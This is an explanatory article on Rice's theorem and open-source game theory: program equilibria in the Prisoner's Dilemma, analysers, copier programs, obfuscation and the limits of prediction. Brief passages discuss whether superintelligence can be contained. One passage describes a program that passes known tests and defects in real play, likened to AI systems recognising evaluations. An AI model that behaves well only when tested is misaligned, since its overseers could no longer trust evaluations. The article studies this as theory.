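# Rice's theorem and the limits of predicting an agent's choices from its source code

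## Rice's theorem and games between programs that read each other

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do. The American logician Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his 1951 doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University. He showed that no algorithm can examine the source code of any program and always correctly decide whether the program's behavior has a given nontrivial property. A property is nontrivial as long as some programs have it and others don't. For example, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it ever stops, or whether it squares its input.

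Open-source game theory studies games whose players are programs with access to each other's source code. Each program can inspect its opponent's code before it returns a move, and the programs of most interest cooperate only with opponents that will cooperate in return. Whether an opponent will cooperate is a fact about what a program does, so it falls under Rice's theorem. Researchers have nevertheless written programs that inspect their opponents, cooperate with some of them and are never exploited by a defector. This is consistent with the theorem, because a program can often manage by answering an easier question than the one the theorem covers.

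### The program game

The game underneath is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D), neither seeing the other's choice. In the version used here the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Other player: C | Other player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1). If each player maximizes their own score, both defect and get 0, though both would have got 2 by cooperating. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers who must each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use.

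In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program receives the other's source code and returns C or D, and the two moves determine the payoffs. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) traces the idea to a 1988 article by Howard. Tennenholtz gave it its standard formal treatment. Critch, Dennis and Russell named the field open-source game theory in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). They point out that the players need not be software, since one company can read another's bylaws.

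A program usually has access to its own source code as well as its opponent's. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assumes this access but adds that the same results hold without it, because a programmer can write a quine, a program that reproduces its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. A program may also run forever and return nothing. Tennenholtz avoids this by using a programming language without loops, in which every program halts. For richer languages, he requires each program to reach a move whatever the other programs are. The 2022 paper also allows a program that never halts to be treated as having played a default move, such as D.

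A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which players choose programs instead of moves. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. Suppose U₁(p, q) and U₂(p, q) are the two players' payoffs when player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every program p′ and U₂(p, q) ≥ U₂(p, q′) for every program q′.

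The simplest programs ignore what they read. CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, because no program scores more than 0 against DefectBot. Two CooperateBots do not, because either player could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to DefectBot. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) generalize the DefectBot result. They prove that if the underlying game has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, the programs that always play those moves form a program equilibrium. Access to source code therefore removes no equilibrium of this kind, but it can add others.

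When two programs cooperate with each other, each player gets 2. A player can get more only by defecting against a cooperator, which yields 3. Switching programs therefore benefits a player exactly when the new program defects and the other player's program still cooperates with it. So a pair of mutually cooperating programs is an equilibrium if and only if both are unexploitable, meaning that neither ever cooperates with a program that defects against it. Any program that defects can exploit CooperateBot, while DefectBot is unexploitable but never gets its player 2. A player who wants 2 in equilibrium needs an unexploitable program that cooperates with at least one program.

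An obvious strategy for a program is to cooperate if its opponent returns C when given the program's source code, and to defect otherwise. This works only if some procedure can determine, for every possible opponent, whether it returns C on that input.

### The halting problem

The difficulty arises from programs that may run forever on some inputs. Such a program computes a partial function, which may have no value for some inputs. A partial function is computable if some program returns its value wherever it has one and runs forever on all other inputs.

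The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually halts on that input. No algorithm solves it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the full proof, which supposes that some program H does solve it and derives a contradiction. One can use H to write a program E that takes the text of any program p and checks whether p halts when given its own text as input. E then loops forever if p halts and stops if p doesn't. When given its own text, E would therefore halt if and only if it doesn't halt, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. The proof holds however sophisticated H is and however long it takes to answer.

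### The theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem extends this failure from halting to behaviour in general. Let F be a set that contains some but not all partial computable functions. Then no algorithm decides, for every program, whether the function the program computes belongs to F.

The set F represents a semantic property, which depends only on what a program outputs for each input. Two programs with different source code can compute the same function, in which case either both have the property or neither does. A property is decidable if a single algorithm that always halts can correctly determine whether any given program has it. By Rice's theorem, every nontrivial semantic property is undecidable.

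Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, published the result from the thesis he had written under Paul Rosenbloom. It appears there as a corollary, stated in terms of recursively enumerable sets, which are sets of numbers whose members some program can list. Rice showed that no nontrivial property of such sets is decidable from the programs that list them. Unlike most textbooks, he first considered tests that confirm every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. He proved that any nontrivial property with such a test must hold of the set of all non-negative integers. If an algorithm could decide a nontrivial property, then both the property and its negation would have such tests, so both would hold of that set, which is a contradiction.

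The textbook proof of Rice's theorem converts a decider for behaviour into a decider for halting. The proof is short enough to carry out directly for the question that matters in the game.

Let s be the source code of my program, a fixed piece of text, and consider the property "returns C when given s". The property is semantic, because it depends only on a program's output on the input s. It is nontrivial, because CooperateBot has it and DefectBot lacks it. Suppose an algorithm A decided it for every program. Take any program M and any input w, and write the following program, called Q:

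```
Q(opponent's source code):
    run M on input w
    return C
```

Q ignores its opponent. If M halts on w, Q gets past its first line and returns C to every opponent, exactly as CooperateBot does. If M does not halt on w, Q never reaches its second line and returns nothing. So Q returns C when given s if and only if M halts on w. An algorithm can write Q by pasting the text of M and w into a template, without running Q. It could therefore decide whether M halts on w by writing Q and giving its text to A. That would solve the halting problem for every M and w, which no algorithm can do, so A does not exist.

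The same construction proves the general theorem. For any nontrivial semantic property, a program that loops on every input either has the property or lacks it. If it lacks the property, some other program K has it, and we can build a program Q that runs M on w and then behaves like K. Q has the property exactly when M halts on w. If the looping program has the property, we choose a K that lacks it, and Q then has the property exactly when M does not halt on w. Bédard remarks that the halting problem "contaminates" a great many others in this way.

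### A program that waits for an odd perfect number

The construction works even with an ordinary M. A perfect number is a positive whole number whose divisors, including itself, add up to twice the number. The smallest is 6, since 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12, and the next are 28, 496 and 8,128. All known examples are even. Mathematicians have wondered for more than 2,000 years whether an odd one exists, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Open a New Front on an Ancient Number Problem* (2020).

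Suppose a program M goes through the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, adds up the divisors of each, and halts if the sum is twice the number. A beginner could write M in a few lines. A player in the program game could then submit the program "run M, then return C", which cooperates if and only if an odd perfect number exists. No one knows whether one does, so a rival programmer could understand every character of the program and still not know what it will do.

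Whether an odd perfect number exists was still an open question in 2026. In *On odd perfect numbers with exactly one even exponent greater than 2*, Ochem and Zelinsky (2026) show that any number of the kind named in the title would be divisible by 3 raised to the power of 23 billion. *Strongly Pseudoperfect Numbers* (2026) examines a family that would include every odd perfect number. If the family were empty, no odd perfect number could exist, but it contains 1,102,725. Running the program doesn't help either. *Certified Minimal-Prime Branch Closures for Odd Perfect Numbers* (2026) cites a proof that any odd perfect number exceeds 10¹⁵⁰⁰, and a computer that checked 10¹⁸ candidates every second would need more than 10¹⁴⁸¹ seconds to reach that bound.

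A decider for cooperation would have to answer every mathematical question of the form "does this search ever succeed?", because the same template turns each one into a question about whether some program cooperates. The example does not show that the odd perfect number question is itself undecidable. Someone may yet prove that there are none, which would also prove that this program never returns C.

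### What remains possible

Tennenholtz takes from John von Neumann the observation that a program is both a set of instructions for a computer and a file that another program can read and compare with other files. Facts about the file, such as its length, whether it contains a given line, or whether it matches another file character for character, are syntactic properties. These are easily decidable, and Rice's theorem does not concern them. But a test that relies on them can treat programs differently even when they behave identically. Every computable function has infinitely many programs, and adding a comment to CooperateBot changes its text without changing its behaviour. A test of the text may accept the original and reject the copy, though no opponent could distinguish them by playing them.

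A program's text can still carry reliable information about its behaviour. The one-line program "return C" certainly cooperates. Tennenholtz's loop-free language is a more useful case, since the text shows that a program has no loops, which guarantees that it halts. But the language also excludes a great many programs that contain loops and still halt. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can admit every program that always halts and reject all others, because always halting is a nontrivial semantic property. Counting endless running as D defines the payoffs on paper, but the rule is no easier to enforce, because an umpire watching a program run can't tell one that will eventually cooperate from one that will never answer.

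Undecidability means that no single algorithm is right about every program. Rice himself noted, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." DefectBot's choice, for example, is obvious from its source code. Even for the program that waits for an odd perfect number, one of two trivial algorithms, "answer yes" and "answer no", is correct. Nobody knows which, because mathematicians haven't settled whether an odd perfect number exists, not because of Rice's theorem. The theorem also doesn't rule out predicting a finite list of programs, since some finite table contains all the right answers. Duclaux and colleagues assume a finite set of admissible programs, any two of which halt when they play each other, so one could fill in the table by running every pair. The theorem applies fully when an opponent may submit any program, and the opponent can then choose one that is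 hard to predict.

The most important relaxation for the game is to give up on one of the two answers. A property is semi-decidable if an algorithm confirms every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. "Returns C when given my source code" is semi-decidable because a program can run its opponent on that input and confirm the yes if the opponent returns C. Similarly, Theorem 1 of Rice's paper shows that one can confirm, though not in general refute, that a program's list of outputs includes a given number. No algorithm can confirm every no for these properties, because running it alongside the test for yes would decide them, which Rice's theorem rules out.

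Mathematical proof cannot always identify programs that never cooperate, either. Suppose a formal system proved only true statements and could prove, of every program that never halts, that it never halts. Then, as Bédard explains, one could alternate between running a program and searching for a proof that it never halts. Either the program would halt or the proof would turn up, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible. So for any formal system that proves only true statements, there are programs that never cooperate but that the system cannot prove to be uncooperative.

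A program can avoid exploitation without being able to confirm that an opponent will defect. It can cooperate when it confirms that the opponent will cooperate and defect in every other case, provided it stops searching at some point. It will then defect against some opponents that would have cooperated. Static analysers, which look for faults in code without running it, make similar errors. The University of Bristol's course notes *Rice's theorem* explain that these tools can exist only because they miss some errors and report others that are not there. In the game, cooperating with a defector gives −1, where defecting would have given 0. Defecting against an unconditional cooperator gives 3. But if the opponent is a cautious program that cooperates only with confirmed cooperators, both programs defect and get 0 when they could have had 2. Most of the design work in open-source game theory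 goes into reducing the number of these missed agreements without making programs cooperate with defectors.

A player also needs to know only what the opponent returns on one input, the player's own source code. What the opponent returns on other inputs doesn't affect the payoff. The Bristol notes give an example of a question about one input, "returns 0 on input 0", and an example of a question about all inputs, "halts on all inputs". Both are undecidable over all programs. If we consider only always-halting programs, which return an answer on every input, the single-input question becomes decidable, because one can run the program on that input and wait.

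Even among programs that always halt, no algorithm can decide which ones cooperate with every opponent. Consider a program that reads an opponent's text of n characters, runs M on w for n steps, and defects if M has halted by then and cooperates otherwise. This program always halts. If M halts on w, it defects against some sufficiently long opponent, and if M never halts, it cooperates with everybody. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart would solve the halting problem. Rice proved a general version of this in 1953, for the sets of outputs that always-halting programs produce, and observed that restricting the question to what he called "better-behaved" functions does not help. Asking whether an opponent cooperates with everybody is therefore harder than the game requires, since a player only needs to know what the opponent will do against it.

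Researchers in open-source game theory have developed three ways around Rice's theorem. A program can cooperate only with an opponent whose source code is identical to its own, as in Tennenholtz's original proposal. It can search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and defect if it finds none within a fixed length, a method that Critch and colleagues study. Or it can run the opponent, as programs do in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) and in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. This third method needs some guarantee that the run will stop, because two programs that each begin by running the other would otherwise never finish.

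## The claim that reading source code tells an agent nothing

Some people have drawn the much stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem that an agent can't learn anything useful about another agent from its source code. A clear example is *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The poster noticed that arguments about decision theory often contain the same step: agent A has agent B's source code, so A can analyse it to determine whether B has some property X. The poster objects that, for any nontrivial X, no A can do this reliably for an arbitrary B.

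The post was prompted by Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that threatens to punish people who didn't help create it. A blackmailer gains only from victims who would give in, so it needs to know how they make decisions. If source code can't reveal this, the poster asks, doesn't that prevent one agent from blackmailing another? The poster adds that clones would have the same problem, because an agent can't reliably determine its decision theory from its own code. In the program game, the same reasoning would make the opponent's code useless, and a player might as well submit DefectBot.

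Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, and "uses a certain decision theory" may not be one. Two programs can make the same move against every opponent even though one calculates expected payoffs and the other looks up its moves in a table. If the property concerns how a program calculates its move, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, though the property may still be hard to detect. The argument is also doubtful for clones, because an agent that examines its own code is dealing with a single program, whereas the theorem concerns algorithms that must handle every program. Clones can compare their source code and conclude that they will make the same move in the same position, whatever that move is.

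### Proofs about particular programs

The first commenter to answer the post points out that one can still prove things about specific programs, for example that a program consisting only of "return 0" halts.

The reply is right, and it defeats the argument as the poster stated it. The poster would need every analyser to fail on the particular agent, but Rice's theorem implies only that each analyser fails on some program. Reading may still not help against the opponent a player meets, which might be the program that waits for an odd perfect number. So how much reading helps depends on which programs people submit.

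A similar dispute arose over whether humans could contain a superintelligent AI. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) assumes that such a system would include every program a universal computer can run, and concludes that strict containment is infeasible. When a journal published the paper in 2021, the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* summarised the result as the claim that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, replies that the argument does not rule out practical safety work. One of its co-authors said in the LessWrong discussion that this type of reasoning "proves too much", since it would imply that we can't show any property of any program.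 The objection is fair against anyone who infers that a particular AI can't be shown to be safe, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that no checker is right about every program.

### Analysers that may answer "unknown"

Rice's theorem allows an analyser that always halts and answers "cooperates", "does not cooperate" or "unknown" about an opponent, with the first two answers always correct. A trivial one answers "unknown" every time. A better one runs the opponent for a million steps and reports its move if it has returned one by then. An even better one also recognises a few thousand patterns of code whose behaviour someone has worked out in advance.

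What the theorem does imply is that every such analyser answers "unknown" about some programs. Given any analyser A, one can write down an example. Let s be the source code of the player who uses A, so that A's task is to predict what an opponent returns when given s. Now consider this opponent:

```
Q(opponent's source code):
    run A on Q's own source code
    if A answers "cooperates": return D
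    otherwise: return C
```

Q would return D if A answered "cooperates" and C if A answered "does not cooperate", so A would be wrong either way. Since A is never wrong, it must answer "unknown", and Q therefore returns C. A can't recognise that Q cooperates, but anyone who knows that A is never wrong can infer from this argument that it does.

A programmer could improve A by adding a line that recognises the text of Q, but the same construction would then produce a different program on which the improved analyser fails. Any analyser can be improved in this way, so there is no best one, and none recognises all cooperators.

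This limitation is serious only if such programs turn up often. Someone would have to build Q deliberately, with A in mind. Writing a program that is hard for everybody to predict, such as one that searches for an odd perfect number, requires no knowledge of A, but a player would still have to choose to submit it.

### Code written for others to verify

A player who wants the cooperative payoff has a good reason not to submit such a program. If the opponent cooperates only when its analyser returns "cooperates", a cooperative program with tangled code loses the 2 points it could have had. The player can avoid this loss by writing clearly. A defector gains nothing from tangled code, because the opponent defects whether the analyser returns "unknown" or "does not cooperate".

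Clear code also has drawbacks. An agent that handles complicated situations can't be a three-line program. It could decide whether to cooperate in a short, separate routine and leave the rest of its code as complicated as necessary, but the analyser must then also check that the rest can't override the routine. The players also need some shared idea of what counts as clear, since one analyser may easily verify a program that another can't. If the routine contains a mistake, every opponent can read and exploit it.

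A more basic limitation is that only some agents want others to predict them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cautious cooperators both do. In the blackmail case, the blackmailer has a reason to write readable code because it wants its threat to be credible, but its target may prefer code that is hard to read. Part of the poster's conclusion holds here, because a target that knows which analyser the blackmailer uses can write code that this analyser cannot classify. Whether that protects the target depends on what the blackmailer does when the analyser returns "unknown".

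### Languages in which every program halts

Another commenter mentions programming languages such as Coq and Idris, whose type systems can guarantee that programs halt. A type system labels each part of a program with the kind of value it produces, such as a number or a list, and the compiler rejects programs whose parts don't fit together. Coq also rejects any program that it can't verify will halt. For example, it accepts a program that calls itself if each call works on a smaller piece of the input than the one before. The commenter observes that passing this check amounts to a machine-made proof that the program halts. In Idris, the guarantee covers only functions that the compiler has checked as "total".

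Like Tennenholtz's loop-free language, Coq rejects some programs that do halt, so its termination checker does not violate Rice's theorem. If both players must use a language that accepts only programs that halt, anyone outside the game can find out a player's move by running that player's program.

An analyser written in an unrestricted language can predict all the players by running them, but the players can't all predict one another this way, because no program in their restricted language can run every other program in it. If one could, a programmer could also write, in the same language, a program that takes any text p, runs p on p, and returns the opposite move. Run on its own text, this program would have to return the opposite of the move it returns, which is impossible.

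Coq's check also guarantees only that a program halts. The earlier program, which defects if M halts on w within as many steps as the opponent's text has characters and cooperates otherwise, can be written in Coq because the number of steps is fixed before the run begins. Coq accepts it without anybody having to know whether M ever halts on w. But the program cooperates with everybody exactly when M never halts on w, so "cooperates with everybody" remains undecidable even for programs that Coq accepts.

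Let M be the search for an odd perfect number. Any such number exceeds 10¹⁵⁰⁰, so the program cooperates with every opponent whose text is shorter than 10¹⁴⁹⁹ characters, which includes every text that anyone could write down. Nobody knows whether it cooperates with every possible opponent, but a player about to meet it only needs to know that it will cooperate with them.

### What reading adds to running

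A weaker version of the poster's claim, which is harder to dismiss, is that an agent can learn something from source code, but nothing it couldn't have learned by running the program. We can make this precise by comparing two observers. A tester can run the program on any inputs for as long as it likes, but never sees the source code. A reader can do the same and also has the code. The weaker claim is then that the tester can establish every semantic property that the reader can.

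Whether reading source code tells an agent anything depends on whether the program might run forever, and on whether the agent must decide every case or only confirm the cases where the answer is yes. Hoyrup's *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* sets out the four combinations, which logicians had settled by the early 1960s.

| | Settle every case, yes or no | Confirm every yes |
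|---|---|---|
| **Programs that may run forever** | Reading adds nothing (Rice) | Reading adds nothing (Rice–Shapiro) |
| **Programs that always halt** | Reading adds nothing (Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield) | Reading adds something (Friedberg) |

The Rice–Shapiro theorem describes exactly what an observer can confirm about an arbitrary program. Each confirmable property corresponds to a list of tests, possibly infinite, that an algorithm can write out. Each test specifies outputs for finitely many inputs, and a program has the property if it passes at least one. "Returns C when given s" is a list with a single test. "Cooperates with at least one opponent" is an infinite list, with one test for each opponent. "Cooperates with everybody" isn't confirmable, because no finite number of moves guarantees it.

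A direct argument shows why the text doesn't help in this last case. Suppose that an algorithm T eventually accepts the text of any program that cooperates with everybody, and never accepts any other program. We can then write a program P that, given an opponent's text of n characters, runs T on P's own text for n steps. P defects if T has accepted by then and cooperates otherwise. If T ever accepts P, then P defects against all sufficiently long opponents, so T was wrong to accept it. If T never accepts P, then P cooperates with everybody, so T should have accepted it. P always halts, so T fails even if it is only given programs that always halt. Hoyrup's own proof relies mainly on a program of this kind.

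Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield proved the corresponding theorem about decisions in 1957, and Ceitin published a version in 1962. If an algorithm can correctly answer yes or no about a semantic property of every always-halting program by reading its text, a tester can also decide that property by running the program. Hoyrup and Rojas (2017) write that the algorithm "cannot do better than just running" the program. This is because a program can run the algorithm on its own text, behave in one way until the algorithm answers, and then change its behaviour. To be right about such programs, the algorithm must base its answer on finitely many of the program's outputs, which a tester can also observe.

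Richard Friedberg found in 1958 that the remaining combination is different. His example is easiest to explain with Kolmogorov complexity, a notion from the 1960s. A number's Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. Call a number n compressible if its complexity is less than log₂ n, which is roughly the number of bits needed to write n out. For example, 2 to the power of a million is compressible because a very short program prints it, but infinitely many numbers are not compressible. One can confirm that n is compressible by running all programs shorter than log₂ n bits side by side until one of them prints n.

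Suppose we number all possible opponents 0, 1, 2 and so on, and consider this property of always-halting programs: either the program cooperates with everybody, or the first opponent it defects against has a compressible number. A tester can't confirm this property for a program that cooperates with everybody, because however many cooperative moves the tester has seen, the first defection might still come at an incompressible number.

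A reader of the source code can confirm that a program has this property. Suppose the program's text is L bits long and the program first defects against opponent n. Adding the instruction "print the number of the first opponent that this program defects against" to the text produces a program that prints n. The instruction takes a fixed number of bits, c, so the complexity of n is at most L + c. If n is greater than 2 to the power of L + c, it must be compressible. So the reader runs the program on every opponent up to that number. If the program cooperates with all of them, it has the property, whether or not it defects later. If it defects against any of them, the reader waits for confirmation that the first such opponent's number is compressible.

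This advantage is real but useless in practice, because even for a program of 100 characters, or 800 bits, the reader would need more than 10²⁴⁰ runs. The property is also a strange one to care about.

Apart from running the program, the reader used the text only to learn its length. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that, for programs that always halt, a reader never needs more than this. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, so the length of any program for the function is an upper bound on its complexity. A reader can confirm a semantic property of always-halting programs if and only if a tester can confirm it when given any upper bound on the function's complexity. For this purpose, a sealed box labelled "the code inside is at most 800 bits long" is as useful as the code itself.

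The bound helps because only finitely many programs are short enough to satisfy it, and at least one of them computes the function in the box. With the bound, the tester can confirm the same facts as the reader, but cannot always reconstruct a correct program. Hoyrup and Rojas show that even if the tester has just two candidate programs, one of them correct, no algorithm can always turn this information and the function's outputs into a correct program.

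Hoyrup uses a guessing game to show the value of knowing an opponent's code. The opponent has a secret number n and produces a list of all programs that eventually print n. It may permanently remove programs it has listed, but the list that remains must be correct. The player has to name n. A player who knows nothing about how the opponent works can't win reliably, because the opponent might still remove any program on the list.

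A player who knows the opponent's source code has a winning strategy. For each number i, the player writes a program that prints i and then runs the opponent to check whether the opponent removes the program from its list. If the opponent ever does, the program prints every number, including n, so the removal was a mistake. An opponent whose final list is correct can therefore never remove one of these programs, and the player can name i as soon as the program for i appears on the list. An upper bound on the length of the opponent's code is also enough. For each i, the player writes one such program for every possible opponent within the bound, then waits for an i whose programs have all appeared and names it.

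A reader can learn more from source code when the programming language is restricted. Hoyrup (2018), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, considers classes of always-halting programs that an algorithm can list one by one. The standard example is the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. In an unrestricted language, any algorithm that tries to list the always-halting programs will either include some that don't always halt or miss some of the functions that always-halting programs compute.

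For these restricted classes, a reader can decide some properties that a tester can't even confirm. Suppose we number the primitive recursive programs and ask whether a given program meets this condition: for every n, some program numbered n or lower makes the same moves as the given program against the first n opponents. If the given program is number 5,000, this is automatically true from n = 5,000 onwards, because the program matches itself. A reader therefore has only finitely many smaller cases to check. A tester can't confirm the condition after any number of tests, because the next moves may always break the pattern. The number of possible sequences of moves doubles with each further opponent, while the number of permitted programs grows by only one.

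Hoyrup shows that conditions of this kind, combined with finite lists of inputs and outputs, generate every property that a reader can confirm. The proof also shows why a bound on the program's number can replace its text. A tester with the bound runs the reader's confirming procedure on every candidate program numbered up to it, and rejects any candidate whose outputs differ from those of the box. A correct candidate is never rejected, so once every candidate has been confirmed or rejected, a correct one has been confirmed and the box must have the property. The proof is harder for unrestricted always-halting functions, because some candidates may run forever instead of producing an output that rules them out.

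A player needs to know what its opponent returns when given s. If the opponent always halts, a tester can find this out by running it once on s, so none of this extra knowledge is needed. The weaker version of the poster's claim is therefore correct for that question, as long as time doesn't matter.

### Readers with limited time

Time matters to a program that has to return a move. Suppose its opponent counts to 10¹⁰⁰ and then returns C. A program that tests the opponent by running it would never see the result, but one that reads the source code could prove almost immediately that the opponent cooperates. The theorems above don't distinguish between testing and reading here because they allow unlimited time.

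Cryptographers have studied efficient readers in their work on obfuscation. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but its text is unintelligible. Ideally, anything a reader could efficiently work out from the new text, they could also efficiently work out by running the program. If every program had such a version, a player could publish its source code and reveal only its behaviour. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) proves that no general method can achieve this.

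"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" starts with a pair of programs that share two long random secrets, α and β. The first program returns β on input α and 0 on every other input. The second takes a program as its input and tests whether that program returns β on α. Someone with the text of both can give the first program to the second and get a positive answer. Someone who can only run them can't distinguish the first program from one that always returns 0 without guessing α. Rewriting the programs doesn't hide this difference, because any version of the first program that behaves the same way still passes the test.

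Barak and colleagues combine and extend these programs to construct a family of programs for which reading the code is far more informative than running it. Their construction assumes there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Anyone who can read an efficient program that computes the same function as a member of the family can quickly recover that member's original source code, but an efficient algorithm that can only run the member cannot predict even one particular bit of that code noticeably better than chance. Barak and colleagues concede that the programs are somewhat contrived.

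Barak and colleagues also ask whether Rice's theorem has an efficient counterpart. The natural setting is circuits, which are programs without loops that take inputs of a fixed length and always finish. A literal translation of the theorem fails, since one can easily check whether a circuit returns 0 on the input 0. That check only requires running the circuit once, so they conjecture that if an efficient algorithm can decide a semantic property from a circuit's text, another efficient algorithm can decide it by running the circuit, knowing only its size. The size plays the same role here as the bound on Kolmogorov complexity did when time was unlimited.

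In a more general form of the conjecture, the algorithm has to be right only about circuits of a certain kind. This form is false if one-way functions exist, because the family just described is then a counterexample. The original conjecture was still open when Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues studied it as the Black-Box Hypothesis in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (2017).

The paper's central example applies directly to the game. Suppose a circuit reads an opponent's text of n bits and returns 0 for C and 1 for D, and we want to know whether it ever defects. A tester who can only run the circuit needs on the order of 2ⁿ runs to find out, which is about 10⁹⁰ for n = 300. A reader who has the circuit itself faces a problem called Circuit-SAT, which has no known efficient algorithm, though no one has proved that none exists. If the Black-Box Hypothesis is true, there is no such algorithm,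 which would settle the famous question of whether P equals NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). So proving the hypothesis must be very hard.

Impagliazzo and colleagues give evidence that refuting the hypothesis would also be hard. Suppose a property is easy to decide from a circuit's text, and some fairly simple circuit gains or loses that property when any one of a huge number of its outputs changes. Then one could use the property to solve Circuit-SAT much faster than by trying every input. To test a circuit, one would combine it with the simple circuit so that one of the simple circuit's outputs changes if the tested circuit ever returns 1, and then check whether the property changes. They conjecture that the hypothesis is false exactly when Circuit-SAT has a reasonably efficient algorithm.

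These results leave it unclear whether an efficient reader has an advantage on questions about all opponents. But anyone who has an agent's circuit can find a single move by evaluating the circuit on the input s.

### Changes that the other player cannot see

When a player has less than the full text of its opponent's program, it matters whether the information it has is tied to the opponent's actual move. Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about this, using a model in which each program receives a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted instead of the opponent's code. Two programs are indistinguishable to the other player if they produce the same distribution.

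A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every piece of information that program might receive, and every move in the game, there is an indistinguishable replacement program that makes that move on receiving that information. If both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomizes, the equilibria of the program game have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the underlying game.

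Suppose that a player's program cooperates in a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The player could replace it with an indistinguishable program that defects. The opponent's program would receive the same information and make the same move, so the player would gain one point. Therefore, no program equilibrium can contain a cooperator, and both players defect and get 0.

An opponent with full access to the code can tell all the programs apart, so the theorem doesn't apply and cooperation remains possible. Duclaux and colleagues also show that a player can have undetectable deviations only if every group of indistinguishable programs contains at least one program for each possible move. With 1,000 admissible programs and two moves, undetectable deviations therefore require the opponent's observations to sort the programs into 500 groups or fewer. Having so few groups is necessary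 but not sufficient, because a group of any size might consist entirely of programs that make the same move.

Their example of an undetectable deviation is a program that passes a fixed set of tests. If a player sees only how its opponent behaves on 1,000 sample inputs, the opponent can submit a program that cooperates on all 1,000 and defects on everything else. Testing can deter this only if the program can't tell the test inputs from those in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues compare this with the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them. In the program game, a player can avoid the problem by testing its opponent on s, the input the opponent will receive in play, because a deterministic program makes the same move both times.

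The theorem also explains why an analyser that often answers "unknown" can still support cooperation. If the analyser never wrongly answers "cooperates", an opponent that switches from a verified cooperator to a defector no longer gets that answer, so the player sees the change and stops cooperating.

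## Programs that try to predict each other

If testing an opponent on s reveals its move, a player could submit a program that carries out the test during the game:

```
Copier(opponent's source code):
    run the opponent on Copier's own source code
    return the move it returns
```

Against CooperateBot, the copier gets C from its test run and returns C, so both players score 2. Against DefectBot, it gets D and returns D, so both score 0. No deterministic program can exploit the copier, because it returns C only if the opponent returned C in the test run on that same input.

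When two copiers play each other, neither ever returns a move. The first runs the second, which begins by running the first, and so on. Every simulation waits for the one inside it, and there is no innermost one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes this as an infinite regress.

The copier has no loop of its own, and it halts against every program that always halts. But when any two programs each begin by running the other, neither halts, whatever they would have done with the result.

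A deterministic copier can't be programmed to stop once the simulations are ten layers deep, because it receives the same input in every layer and so does the same thing in each. If it stopped in the tenth layer, it would also have stopped in the first, before running anything. A program that stops at random, like Grounded FairBot, doesn't have this problem. Making the copier cooperate at once with its own text helps little, because if one player adds a comment to the program, the two texts differ and the regress returns.

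A time limit guarantees an answer. Suppose the copier runs its opponent for at most a million steps and returns D if it has no move by then. Two of these copiers defect against each other. A copier that finished simulating the other would take more steps than the other, but both run the same program on the same input, so they must take the same number of steps. The simulation therefore runs out of time, and both players get 0. If the copier returned C after a timeout instead, two copiers would get 2 each, but an opponent could exploit this version by counting to a million before returning D.

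### The contrary program

Perhaps a cleverer method of prediction could avoid these problems. Let P be any predictor that takes a program's text and an input, always halts, and answers C or D. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write a program that applies P to its own text:

```
Contrary(opponent's source code):
    run P on Contrary's own source code and the opponent's source code
    if P answers C: return D
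    if P answers D: return C
```

Contrary always halts because P does, and it always makes the move P predicts it won't make. So no always-halting predictor is right about all always-halting programs. The construction resembles the earlier program Q, but the analyser there could answer "unknown" and still be correct, whereas P must predict a specific move.

Someone outside the game can still run Contrary and wait for its move, but this method runs forever on programs that never halt, so it isn't an always-halting predictor. If we use it as P, Contrary begins by running itself, and the regress returns. Contrary then never halts, so the method no longer has to predict it correctly. Every predictor therefore either runs forever on some texts or gives a wrong answer about some program that halts.

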